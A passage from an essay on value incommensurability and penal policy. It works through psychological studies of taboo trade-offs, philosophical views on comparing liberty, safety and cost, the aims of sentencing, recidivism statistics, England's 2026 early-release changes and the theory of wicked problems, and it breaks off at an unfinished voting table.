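Psychologists have tested whether people react as Raz describes. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against money, while a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values.

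In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups in the United States and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as buying a house or paying a lawyer, and nine that American law forbade or did not treat as ordinary sales. These included buying votes, buying the right to a jury trial, and paying someone else to serve the buyer's jail sentence. On an index of moral outrage from 1 to 7, the routine purchases averaged 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. The 12 libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

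The students also rated how willing they were to volunteer to oppose a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had just read the list of taboo purchases averaged 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for those who answered before reading it, and conservatives showed a similar difference. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, meaning that people who have merely thought about a taboo trade-off try to reaffirm the value it threatens. The researchers accept that the list may instead have made the threat seem more real.

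In their second experiment, 228 participants read a story about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1m on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he found the decision easy or agonised over it.

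| Average outrage at the director (1 to 7) | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: a child's life or $1m for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: one child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made the director look worse when the choice involved money and better when it was between lives. If the same holds for prisons, the public will judge officials partly by how they describe the choice. Of two officials working from the same table, one who spends months weighing 1,000 person-years of liberty against 500 serious offences may seem conscientious, while one who spends as long weighing prison conditions against $20m may seem callous.

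These findings describe attitudes and do not show that liberty or life has no rate of exchange. Tetlock and colleagues stress that declaring a value infinite is an expressed preference, which people's actual choices may contradict. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. If a change of wording can remove the outrage, the outrage is weak evidence about the underlying goods. The libertarians' indifference supports the same conclusion, although there were only 12 of them.

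The results also fit Chang's diagnosis better than Raz's. In the taboo story, outrage averaged 5.41 when the director spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. People who thought a child's life and $1m were literally incomparable would have no reason to think one choice worse than the other. Most participants apparently thought saving the child was much better. A defender of Raz could reply that they condemned the director for breaking a duty to the child, not for picking the less valuable option.

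### Comparisons that serve no purpose

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from a different theory of value, in which calling something good means, roughly, that it is rational to take a favourable attitude towards it, such as love, respect or admiration. On her view, judgments of value exist to guide our attitudes and actions. If a judgment about which of two goods is better overall would guide no attitude or action, it is neither true nor false, and the goods are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that "constitutive indeterminacy" would be a more accurate name for her view. In this respect, her view resembles the vagueness reading of hard comparisons.

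Anderson describes three ways in which a comparison can lack a purpose, and Chang has an answer to each.

- *It may be pointless.* Nobody needs a ranking of every artwork ever made. Chang answers that a comparison which is silly in the abstract can become useful in a particular choice. A judge in a youth art competition may have to compare a bad poem with some subway graffiti. She cannot think of any comparison that could never matter in this way.
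- *It may be better to leave the choice to whim or mood*, as on a free Sunday afternoon. Chang answers that permission to choose a dessert on a whim doesn't remove every reason to compare the desserts, for example on nutrition. And such cases are few and not the important ones, because the debate is mainly about choices that require reasons.
- *The goods may play such different roles that comparing them makes no sense.* If you could save your dying mother only by ending a friendship, Anderson thinks you would ask what you owe to each person, not which relationship has more value. Chang answers that this assumes two things can be compared only if they share some value, and they need not.

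By Anderson's test, "S is a better penal policy than R" looks like a judgment with a purpose, since a ministry has to adopt one and explain why. But her third case describes much thinking about punishment well. A judge passing sentence asks what the offender deserves and what the court owes the victim, and does not usually ask how much total value each possible sentence would produce. It is less clear that a ministry could also decide by asking what it owes each group, because it owes something to prisoners, victims and taxpayers, and each policy leaves at least one of these groups worse off than the other policy would.

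Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, brought ideas like Anderson's into law in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He argued that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We may love a child, respect a colleague, and merely use a tool. On his account, goods are incommensurable when we cannot measure them on a single metric without distorting our considered judgments about what kind of goods they are. A legal system that translates everything into one metric may therefore misdescribe what it protects. If a court treated a year of wrongful imprisonment as the same kind of thing as a large unpaid bill, it would miss part of the wrong, even if it awarded the right damages.

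Sunstein accepts that people choose between incommensurable goods all the time, that they can have good reasons for their choices, and that goods incommensurable in his sense may still be comparable. His argument therefore allows that a ministry may be able to rank S and R. He objects to a single score because it would leave out information the ministry and the public should have. He favoured official accounts that list the different effects of a regulation separately, as the four rows of the prison table do.

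One can accept this and still calculate a score, provided it is published alongside the separate effects, not instead of them. *Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment* goes further and argues that law loses something important if it rejects incommensurability on principle. It argues that neither procedures for reaching consensus nor attempts to harmonise all of law's values can fully remove tragic conflicts. A judge who pretends otherwise may tell the losing party that nothing of value was sacrificed, which is the kind of concealment Berlin warned about.

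### Loss, regret and priority

James Griffin argues that irreplaceability, where no gain can restore what was lost, is easily mistaken for incommensurability. If the minister chooses R, prisoners will serve 1,000 person-years that they would have spent at home under S, and no reduction in crime will give those years back. People often take regret over such a loss as a sign that the two options had no common measure.

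Irreplaceable losses also occur when one option is plainly better. Someone who much prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the taste of chocolate. For the evaluator with ℓ at 0.2, R scores 230 points more than S, so she has no doubt which policy is better, but she can still regret the lost years.

Moral dilemmas don't settle the question either. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The same value is at stake in both options, and they may be equally bad. Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. His case is a better candidate for incommensurability because the two options served different values. But his agony supports incommensurability only if irreplaceable loss doesn't explain it.

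Griffin also describes two patterns that people sometimes call incommensurability, although both are compatible with measurement. One value *trumps* another if even the smallest amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. If safety trumped everything else, no finite amount of money or liberty would make up for an offence, so there would be no exchange rate. Any two policies that differed in safety would still be easy to rank, with R first, K second and S last.

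Over a limited range, a trump can even look like an ordinary rate. Suppose that no two policies could ever differ by as much as $1bn in cost. An evaluator who gave one point for each offence avoided and one point for each $1bn saved would never let money outweigh a single offence. R would score 199.98 on those two criteria and S −299.96. (This works because offences come in whole numbers. If safety could improve by any fraction, a small enough improvement would lose to money.)

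Few people believe that safety trumps liberty in the strict sense. Anyone who did would have to support keeping all 10,000 prisoners locked up for another year if it prevented one offence. Griffin's weaker pattern, *discontinuity*, is more plausible. It holds when enough of one value outranks any amount of another, or when, once we have enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any more of the first. Someone might think, for instance, that once prisons are decent, any gain in liberty matters more than any extra comfort.

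Discontinuity is also compatible with a common metric. Suppose a saving of *x* million dollars is worth 100*x*/(*x* + 40) offences avoided. A saving of $40m is then worth 50 offences avoided, the next $40m adds only about 17, and no saving is worth as much as 100. Preventing 100 offences therefore outranks any amount of money, but every combination of money and offences still gets a number. So a person who says that no sum could justify some level of violence can still accept a single scale, as long as it has no fixed rate of exchange between money and violence.

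### Do choices reveal a rate?

The monist's practical objection to all these arguments is that governments trade liberty and safety against each other every day. A state gives up some liberty for safety when it has prisons, and some safety for liberty when it does not lock up every suspect. Chang observes that people who would not let someone die for any sum of money will still spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Many also accept higher wages for work that exposes them to carcinogens. The monist argues that if people make these exchanges, they must have a rate, even if they would rather not state it.

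A single choice reveals much less than this. Suppose the ministry picks R over S. If it was scoring the policies by fixed rates, we can infer only that

1,000ℓ + 60m − c ≤ 500

where m and c are, as before, its rates for money and prison conditions. With m at 2 and c at 50, ℓ can be anything up to 0.43. If the ministry cares more about conditions and c is 400, ℓ can be as high as 0.78. The choice sets a limit on a combination of three unknown rates, and it does that only if we assume that the rates exist.

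More choices would narrow the limits on ℓ if they were consistent, but they may not be. Suppose the ministry rejects a scheme to release 100 people a year early, which would have led to 30 extra offences. If it is applying a fixed rate, ℓ is at most 0.3. In the same month, it rejects a plan to keep 100 people in prison for an extra year, which would have prevented 40 offences. That implies ℓ is at least 0.4, so no single rate fits both decisions.

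Yet the ministry may have chosen carefully. An official might find every ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable, and change the present policy only if the change is an improvement at every value in that range. She would reject both proposals, because the release scheme is worse than the present policy if ℓ is 0.2 and the longer sentences are worse if ℓ is 0.5. Her choices follow a clear rule, but we can't infer a rate of exchange from them because she doesn't have one.

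A monist can save the fixed rate by adding another criterion. Perhaps the ministry also thinks it unfair to alter sentences that courts have already passed, and this counts against both proposals. That may be true, but the monist has assumed it to make the choices fit a rate, not inferred it from the choices. If a monist may always add a criterion when the numbers conflict, no pattern of choices could count against the theory.

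A better argument for a rate is that inconsistency does harm. Suppose one department releases 100 people a year early, which leads to 50 extra offences, while another refuses to release 100 similar people a year early, although that would lead to only 20. Reversing both decisions would preserve the same amount of liberty with 30 fewer offences. Using the same value of ℓ in both departments would have prevented this waste.

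The argument is persuasive wherever decisions can be exchanged like this, but it doesn't show that liberty and safety have a correct rate. Any shared value of ℓ, whether 0.1 or 0.9, would have avoided the mistake. An official with no rate could also have caught it by looking at the two departments together, because the reversed decisions dominate the original ones.

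## What is prison supposed to achieve?

The table for S and R records only what each policy brings about and has no row for justice. Many people also judge a prison sentence by whether the offender deserves it, and they disagree about which of prison's effects are its purpose. Some want prison to deter people from crime, some want it to keep dangerous people away from the public, and some want it to make prisoners less likely to reoffend after release. Others want offenders to repair the harm they did, and abolitionists think prison is itself a wrong.

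### Three ways to prevent crime

A sentence deters when someone decides not to offend because he fears the punishment. Nobody can directly count the offences this prevents. Researchers can instead compare people who face different penalties but are otherwise alike, such as young men just under and just over the age at which adult sentences begin. Comparing crime rates before and after a rise in sentences is less useful, because longer sentences also prevent crime by keeping more offenders in prison.

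Imprisoning offenders prevents crime by incapacitation if they would otherwise have offended outside, even if prison neither deters nor reforms anyone. The most direct evidence is how often similar people offend when they are released earlier. Their offending rate can overstate the benefit, since a gang may replace an imprisoned drug dealer within a week. Counting only crimes against the public also leaves out assaults between prisoners.

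Rehabilitation succeeds if prisoners no longer want or need to offend once they are free. To show that prison had this effect, we have to compare prisoners with similar people who received a different sentence. The Independent Sentencing Review's *Final report and proposals for reform*, published in 2025 for England and Wales, cites government analysis linking community and suspended sentences to less reoffending than prison terms of under 12 months. Courts tend to imprison people with worse records, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are closely matched. It is easier to assess what prisons do to rehabilitate people. In 2022–23, inspectors rated work, education and other purposeful activity as poor or not sufficiently good in all but one of the adult men's prisons they visited.

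The offences row in our table combines all three effects. Suppose the 1,000 people whom S keeps out of prison commit 200 serious offences a year, and other people commit 100 more because they fear prison less. The ministry could reduce the first 200 offences by choosing more carefully whom to release early, but this would do little about the other 100. If the released prisoners committed all 300, careful selection might remove most of the harm S does. An official who knows only the total can't tell which case applies.

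R is easier to interpret. It leaves sentences unchanged, so longer confinement can't explain its 200 fewer offences, and better prisons are unlikely to deter more people. Rehabilitation is the most plausible explanation.

### Restoration and abolition

Supporters of restorative justice see a crime mainly as harm to a person, which the offender should repair by apologising, paying compensation or doing useful work. They judge success by whether he does what he agreed to and whether the victim thinks it was enough. The evidence has to come largely from victims, who differ in what they want. The Sentencing Council writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, and its paper *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* suggests that people may respond better to a milder sentence that recognises the harm than to a harsher one that seems perfunctory. Victims' groups told the Independent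 Sentencing Review that victims often most want the offending to stop.

For prison abolitionists, success means fewer prisoners and, eventually, other institutions that make prison unnecessary. They don't think better prisons would solve the problem. The American philosopher and activist Angela Davis argues in *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003) that reform efforts have helped make prison seem inevitable.

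Whether evidence could change an abolitionist's mind depends on why she opposes prison. If she opposes it because she thinks it fails to reduce violence, proof that it does should matter to her. If she thinks it is wrong to lock people up whatever the benefit, such proof won't change her mind, but she still needs to explain how to protect the public from the few people who would kill or rape again if they were free.

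### Why desert is different

Judging a sentence by desert means asking whether it fits the offence, whatever its effects. That depends on how much harm the offender did or intended and how far he was to blame. A judge can know all of this when she passes sentence, and nothing that happens afterwards changes whether the sentence was deserved. If a man serves two years that he deserved and robs someone the day after his release, his sentence failed to rehabilitate him, but it was still deserved. Ten years for stealing a bicycle would be undeserved even if the thief never stole again.

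Surveys can show how serious people think different offences are, but public beliefs about what offenders deserve could be mistaken, as they were when courts hanged people for petty theft.

Before the ministry could add a fifth row to the table, for years of undeserved imprisonment, it would have to decide how many of the 1,000 person-years that S removes were undeserved. If offenders deserved all of them, removing them would count as a gain in the liberty row and a loss of justice in the new one.

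A total would also misrepresent what many retributivists believe. Retributivists hold that offenders should be punished because they deserve it, and most of them treat desert as a limit on what the state may do to each person. They would object to imprisoning one innocent man for a year even if this spared two other innocent men a year each, although the total in the fifth row would improve.

With these complications in mind, S and R compare with the present policy, K, as follows.

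| Standard | S: shorter sentences | R: better prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | better if present sentences are too long, worse if they are right or too short | same sentences, with less hardship that no court ordered |
| Deterrence | probably weaker | unchanged or slightly weaker |
| Incapacitation | weaker, with 1,000 fewer people inside | unchanged |
| Rehabilitation | unclear | probably better |
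| Restoration | unclear | unclear |
| Abolition | better, with fewer people in prison | worse for those who oppose any spending on prisons |

R looks better than S by all three standards of crime prevention, but an abolitionist will usually favour S. She counts the 1,000 empty beds as a success, although they are a failure by the standard of incapacitation. We can't determine from the table which policy is more just, because it doesn't show how long sentences ought to be.

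### How many years does an offence deserve?

The legal scholar Andreas von Hirsch has done more than most to turn desert into a usable standard. In *Commensurability and crime prevention*, he requires equal punishment for equally blameworthy conduct, along with ordinal and cardinal proportionality. *Ordinal proportionality* means that the ranking and spacing of penalties should reflect the relative gravity of the offences. *Cardinal proportionality* concerns the absolute size of the penalties. *Retributivism and Proportionality* illustrates the difference with ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which would be disproportionate even if worse crimes brought longer terms.

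Suppose that under K a burglar serves one year, a robber three and a murderer fifteen. The ministry could carry out S by cutting every sentence by a tenth, to 0.9, 2.7 and 13.5 years. If courts kept sending the same number of people to prison, the prison population would eventually fall by a tenth, from 10,000 to 9,000. Robbers would still serve three times as long as burglars, so ordinal proportionality can't determine whether K or this version of S is more just. It does count against some other versions, such as one that cut only robbery sentences, to ten months, because robbers would then serve less time than burglars.

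These terms don't mean quite what they mean in Stevens's classification of scales. When a critic pointed this out, von Hirsch replied that he was free to use "ordinal" differently as long as he defined it. That is fair, but the difference matters here because an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense only ranks offences, which is not enough to space penalties correctly. A court that follows von Hirsch also has to know how much worse robbery is than burglary.

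Even the ranking of crimes by seriousness may be incomplete. The philosopher Douglas Husak asks whether a single scale can rank them all, given that some are wrong because of the harm they cause and others for different reasons. The *Sentencing Act 2020*, the main sentencing statute in England and Wales, requires courts to consider both the offender's culpability and the harm he caused, intended or might have foreseen. A careless driver who kills a child does more harm than a man who poisons a rival's coffee that the rival never drinks, but the poisoner is more to blame. Someone could be unable to rank these two crimes for the same reason that an official is unable to rank S and R.

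Setting the overall level of punishment is harder still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* notes that if only the ranking of penalties mattered, penalties could run from a $1 fine to a $100 fine, or from 40 to 60 years in prison, and still be proportionate. Both systems seem absurd. The supplement describes a compromise that sets some penalties within broad acceptable ranges and others by how the offences rank.

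Husak asks how far social convention sets the anchors. It could play a large part if punishment expresses blame, as von Hirsch's own theory holds. If years in prison partly express how badly someone behaved, a country could express the same blame with shorter sentences once everyone understood the new scale. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, identifies three problems with how the theory justifies and distributes punishment, and argues that some of them have no solution.

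The rankings of S, R and K by cost, safety and liberty were each complete, but a ranking by desert may not be. If three years and 2.7 years both fall within the acceptable range for robbery, desert gives us no reason to prefer either, even before we weigh it against safety or money.

### Lists of purposes

Legislatures often list the aims of punishment without ranking them. Section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020* requires a court sentencing an adult to have regard to five purposes: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation. It assigns them no weights and provides no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

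A judge might have to sentence a 20-year-old addict for his fourth burglary. Public protection may call for a long prison term, rehabilitation for drug treatment in the community, and reparation for a job that lets him pay his victims back. The judge must consider all of these, but other parts of the Act narrow her choice. Sentencing guidelines give a range for each offence and a starting point that depends on its seriousness, and a prison term must normally be the shortest that is commensurate with that seriousness. In practice, seriousness therefore has a larger role than its place in a list of five suggests.

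Parliament can choose a main aim, as it did in 1998 when it made preventing offending the main aim of youth justice. The *Sentencing Act 2020* preserves the courts' duty to consider that aim when they sentence anyone under 18.

The American federal statute *18 U.S.C. § 3553* lists similar purposes. A sentence should reflect the seriousness of the offence and provide just punishment, deter crime, protect the public from the defendant, and give him training, medical care or other treatment. The statute also requires the sentence to be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for these purposes.

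This gives a single number when the purposes agree. But suppose that just punishment for an offence is between two and four years, deterring others takes three, and protecting the public from this defendant takes six. Any sentence long enough to protect the public is then too long to be just. The statute has no rule for deciding which purpose should give way. Federal law is clearer about treatment. Another section of the code states that imprisonment is not an appropriate means of rehabilitation, and in *Tapia v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court held that judges may not lengthen a prison term so that a defendant can complete a treatment programme.

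### Attempts to put the aims in order

Philosophers have tried using different aims to answer different questions about punishment. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should have punishment from the questions of whom it may punish and how severely. He thought that a society should have punishment because it reduces crime, but that the state may punish only people who have broken the law, even if punishing someone else would prevent more crime. In his theory, retribution therefore limits whom the state may punish but is not the reason for having prisons.

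Hart's distinction explains how one person can consistently hold both views. It doesn't help much with S and R, because both policies punish only offenders and keep a prison system in order to reduce crime. They differ in how severely they punish, and for severity Hart required only a rough proportion between the penalty and the offence.

The legal scholar Norval Morris gave desert a more definite role in his theory of limiting retributivism. He thought we can seldom say exactly what an offender deserves, but can say when a sentence is clearly too harsh or too lenient. Desert sets these outer limits, and other aims determine the sentence within them. Morris added a principle of parsimony, under which courts should impose the least severe sentence that achieves its legitimate purposes.

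If the limits for robbery are two and four years, the present sentence of three years and the reduced one of 2.7 years are both permissible. Parsimony favours the shorter sentence unless the longer one serves a purpose. By our figures the longer one does, because S leads to 300 more serious offences a year. Limiting retributivism rules out extreme sentences, but the ministry still needs a value for ℓ, or some other way to decide whether preventing those offences justifies 1,000 person-years in prison.

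Von Hirsch also objects that if other aims may decide everything within the limits, one robber could serve two years and another four for equally blameworthy crimes, because a court thinks the second more dangerous. That violates von Hirsch's requirement of equal punishment for equal blame. Youth makes the conflict worse, since it often reduces an offender's blame while raising the predicted risk that he will reoffend. A defender of Morris can reply that neither robber serves more than he deserves. But the second could still ask why he should serve two extra years for crimes he has not committed.

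### What recidivism leaves out

Officials who see no way to weigh all these aims may prefer to judge prisons by recidivism, or reoffending after a sentence, because it seems objective. No agency observes reoffending directly, so governments count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison, and these three measures can give very different results.

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in our invented jurisdiction. Within a year, the police arrest 450 of them and the courts convict 280. A total of 330 return to prison, 130 with new sentences and 200 for breaking the conditions of their release. The recidivism rate is 45%, 28% or 33%, depending on whether it counts arrests, convictions or returns to prison. Now suppose the ministry makes released prisoners attend more appointments, and another 100 go back to prison for missing them. The return rate rises to 43% although nobody has committed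 an extra crime.

Each measure also depends on what officials do. Rearrests rise when the police watch former prisoners more closely, and some of the people rearrested did nothing wrong. Reconviction figures leave out unsolved crimes, and may leave out recent ones if the courts are slow. The Independent Sentencing Review gives a proven reoffending rate of 27.5% for adult offenders in England and Wales, but much reoffending is never proven.

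Recent English figures show how easily people mistake a return to prison for reoffending. In October 2026, the government began releasing some prisoners after a third of their sentences. About a month later, the chief constable of Greater Manchester said that 22% of those released there were "already back inside". *Victims 'forced to relocate' out of fear of early release prisoners*, from the British radio station LBC, reported that more than a fifth had reoffended. Some may have committed new crimes, but people can also be sent back for breaking the conditions of their release. A man leaving Brixton prison said that people returned for missing a single appointment, according to London Loves Business' *'Released, recalled, repeat' as Police chief delivers brutal assessment*. Neither his account nor the 22% figure shows how common this was.

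The national count of recalls to prison has a similar problem. LBC's *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding* gives 52,716 recalls in the year to June 2026, up 27% from 41,518 a year earlier. The Ministry of Justice thought policy changes had probably contributed. Most recalled offenders now spend 56 days in prison before another release, whereas previously prisons could hold them until their sentences ended. One person can therefore add several recalls to the total during a single sentence.

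Even a perfect measure of reoffending would miss much of the difference between S and R. In the long run, as many people leave prison each year under S as under K, but they leave after serving less time. If they behave as they would have after a later release, the one-year reoffending rate stays the same, but they commit more offences over their lives because they spend more time free. The reoffending rate would therefore not capture the loss of incapacitation under S, or any new offenders whom shorter sentences no longer deter.

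The recidivism rate doesn't measure whether sentences are deserved or what prison conditions are like. A country that jailed every burglar for life would have no recidivism among burglars, even if the sentences were unjust and the cells were filthy.

### England's Sentencing Review

The Ministry of Justice commissioned the Independent Sentencing Review in October 2024 because prisons in England and Wales were running out of space. To avoid this, the government had already begun releasing some prisoners after 40% of their sentences instead of half. The Review's chair, the former Justice Secretary David Gauke, had to find ways to reduce demand by about 9,500 places, and his main proposals would have saved an estimated 9,800. Freeing up places is not one of the five purposes of sentencing, so the Review had to justify a smaller prison population by other aims.

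Its main argument was about reducing crime. It argued that politicians had given punishment too much weight for two decades without good evidence that longer sentences deter people or reduce reoffending. It also cited cost, comparing £53,801 a year to hold a prisoner with about £3,150 to supervise an additional person on a court order in the community. It accepted that prison must always have room for the most dangerous offenders.

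The Review recommended that crime reduction become an overarching principle governing all five purposes, and that the law say there is no hierarchy among the five. This is puzzling because crime reduction is already one of the five, so it would have ranked both above the other purposes and equally with them. A charitable reading, based on Hart's distinction, is that reducing crime is the reason for having a sentencing system, but no single purpose has priority when a judge sentences a particular offender. Parliament adopted neither recommendation in section 57. The Sentencing Act 2026 only added the words "including victims of crime" to the purpose of protecting the public.

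The Act made larger changes to the time people serve. Courts must now normally suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, as Clinks' *Sentencing Act 2026* explains. Neilson's *Early release and the progression model* reports that most people serving fixed terms would now serve a third of their sentence instead of 40% or half. Those convicted of serious violent or sexual offences would serve half instead of two-thirds, so someone with a six-year sentence would leave after three years rather than four.

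Objections began in the summer of 2026, before the new release points took effect. Two of the men convicted of killing a police officer, Andrew Harper, stood to benefit from the change. His widow, Lissie Harper, said offenders learn from such decisions that they will not serve the punishment the courts handed down (LBC, *Prisons facing chaos after Burnham paused early release scheme*). Her objection is about what offenders deserve, so evidence that early release does not increase crime would not answer it.

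The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, paused the scheme. In August, the government excluded people convicted of rape, serious child sexual offences and unlawful killing. Official estimates suggested that 4,500 current prisoners would still leave early between October 2026 and June 2027, and that the exclusions would keep 1,400 others from doing so. After the first releases in October, the domestic abuse charity Refuge objected on safety grounds and told LBC that some survivors had moved to refuges outside their area because they feared the men being released.

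The exclusions follow the gravity of the offence more closely than the risk of reoffending. They cover a driver who killed someone through dangerous driving but not a burglar with a long record, although the burglar may be much more likely to offend again. Desert explains this better than incapacitation does, but imperfectly, because judges had already taken the gravity of each offence into account. If two people each got six years for serious violent crimes, one may now serve four years and the other three, depending on whether their offences are on the list.

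Penal reformers objected to the exclusions for a different reason. Pia Sinha of the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, called them politically understandable but said that they reduced the number of prison places the Act would free and made another round of emergency releases more likely. She also warned, in the same statement (published by Hewson, 2026, in *PRT comment*), that the many new conditions of release could send more people back to prison. Neilson, who works for the Howard League, another penal reform charity, complained that none of the measures would improve daily life in overcrowded prisons. He was asking for R in addition to the policy England had chosen, which was something like S.

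## Can a divided society agree on one measure of success?

The people who argued about early release in England were trying to solve different problems. The government needed prison places, Lissie Harper wanted just punishment, and Refuge wanted safety for survivors of domestic abuse. A measure of success that satisfied one could easily leave out what mattered most to another.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that nearly all public policy is like this. Rittel was a professor of design and Webber a professor of city planning, both at Berkeley, and they thought planners had gone wrong by imitating scientists and engineers. They called finding checkmate in five moves in chess a *tame* problem, because the task is clear and anyone can check the solution. Social problems are *wicked*, by which they meant tricky or malignant, not immoral.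 They listed ten distinguishing properties of wicked problems, several of which make success hard to measure.

### Stating the problem

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because any description of what is wrong already suggests a remedy. If we say the trouble with prisons is overcrowding, we will look for ways to hold fewer people or build more cells. If we say the trouble is that prisoners come out no better than they went in, we will look for something like R. Even the table for S and R depends on someone's choice of four rows. An official mainly worried about prisoners' families would have added a row for children with a parent in prison, and S would probably have done well on it.

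Rittel and Webber use street crime as an example. People blame it on too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, too many guns or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation recommends a different policy. Suppose a city blames too few police and hires more. Arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy. A supporter of the plan can say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that the new officers need more time, or that the extra arrests are themselves a success. Rittel and Webber thought that no rule could settle which explanation is right, and that people choose the one that suits their intentions.

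They also listed possible remedies for street crime, including repealing the laws against marijuana or car theft, which would reduce crime by redefining it. A ministry that judged itself only by the number of offences could improve its score the same way. If 100 of the 300 extra serious offences under S were drug offences, repealing the relevant laws would cut the figure to 200 even if nobody changed their behaviour.

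Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A mathematician knows when she has solved an equation, but a planner stops because he has run out of time, money or patience. People can call his answer good or bad, but not true or false. Many people are entitled to judge it, they judge it by different values, and none has the authority to set the test for the rest.

Rittel and Webber applied this to optimisation, the mathematical search for the best available option. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, a set of constraints, and a measure of performance. They concluded that setting these up is the wicked part of the problem and very likely matters more than the search that follows.

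The prison example supports them. Once an evaluator has values for ℓ, m and c, she only has to pick the largest of three numbers. But the ministry has a fourth option, which is to shorten sentences and also improve the prisons. If the effects simply added up, doing both would gain 1,000 person-years of liberty, save $20m and improve conditions, with 100 more serious offences than K. With m at 2 and c at 50, this combination scores 490 for the evaluator who sets ℓ at 0.5, compared with 280 for S. For the evaluator who sets ℓ at 0.2, it scores 190, just below R. In a model that compared only K, S and R, S would therefore score highest for the first evaluator, even though she would much rather do both, and no calculation inside the model would reveal the mistake.

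### How much of this is about values?

In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos call the ten properties a hodgepodge of truisms, features of decisions in general, and claims that social science has overtaken. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel prize in 2019 for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty, although Rittel and Webber had held that policies do not permit rigorous experiments. The city with too few police could likewise draw lots to decide which districts get the new officers first. Comparing those districts with the ones that had to wait would test the claim that crime would otherwise have risen faster.

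This is a good objection to Rittel and Webber's pessimism about facts, but experiments can't settle the whole dispute. Even if the city learned that the new officers had prevented 50 burglaries and stopped 2,000 innocent people in the street, it would still have to decide whether preventing the burglaries justified the stops.

The ten properties therefore need sorting, and one way to do this is to ask which of the difficulties they describe would disappear if everyone agreed on exact exchange rates between liberty, safety, money and prison conditions.

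| Property of wicked problems | Source of the difficulty | Would agreed exchange rates remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation; the explanation fixes the remedy | unknown causes, and disagreement about which effects matter | partly |
| Answers are good or bad, not true or false | people judge by different values | mostly |
| No stopping rule; no complete list of options | someone may always think of a better policy | no |
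| No final test; no free trial runs; every case is unique | effects last for decades, are hard to undo, and may differ elsewhere | no |
| Every problem is a symptom of another | causes have further causes | no |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | mistakes harm people | no |

Most of the properties Rittel and Webber list concern ignorance or the consequences of mistakes. Even the one that depends most on values doesn't establish incommensurability. They write that the public judges proposals by "different and contradicting scales", but a group with its own scale can still rank every policy. The groups disagree with each other, and Rittel and Webber don't argue that any single evaluator would lack a ranking. Their thesis allows for such an evaluator, though, since an official may find several of the contradicting scales reasonable.

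In *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, the political scientist Brian Head (2022) treats wickedness as a matter of degree and measures it by complexity, uncertainty, and how far people's values diverge. In a classification he developed with John Alford, a problem is "very wicked" when people have conflicting values and know neither what the problem is nor what would solve it. If they know both but their values still conflict, it is only "politically complex". The choice between S and R comes closest to this milder category, because everyone accepts the figures in the table. A real ministry faces a more wicked problem because its estimates are uncertain. Better research would make that problem less wicked, but might leave the ministry with the same disagreement as our invented officials.

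Not everyone accepts that wickedness comes in degrees. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* treats wicked and tame as two types of difficulty. The policy scholar Robert Hoppe, whose objection Head reports, thinks a sliding scale can't save the concept, because the behaviour of political actors is what makes a dispute intractable. Also, if one policy problem involves more uncertainty and another more conflict, we can't say which is more wicked without a way to weigh uncertainty against conflict.

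Another worry is that the theory excuses inaction. A minister who hears that prisons are a wicked problem, with no correct answer, may decide to leave them alone. The American scholar Peter Levine accepts Rittel and Webber's account of social problems, but warns that people could take it to mean there are no solutions. He adds that people who see a single root cause, such as capitalism, state coercion or white supremacy, can dismiss talk of wicked problems as a clumsy defence of the status quo. A prison abolitionist could make the same objection. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, summarises a related complaint that some analysts set the standard of success so high that anything short of transformation counts as defeat.

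But the minister's inference is bad, because leaving prisons alone is also a policy. By our figures, K results in 200 more serious offences a year than R. If planners have no right to be wrong, an official who keeps K has no more right to be wrong than one who adopts S.

Rittel and Webber say less about what the minister should do instead, but they recommend treating planning as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution together. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept of wicked problems altogether and prefer to break a dispute into smaller questions that have partial answers. This could help even if the main choice stays open, because officials who can't agree whether to choose S or R may still agree on whether the ministry could get R's improvements for $15m instead of $20m.

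### A vote that goes in circles

If people are still divided after arguing, the obvious next step is to vote. Suppose the jurisdiction's citizens fall into three groups of equal size, and all of them accept the figures in the table.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
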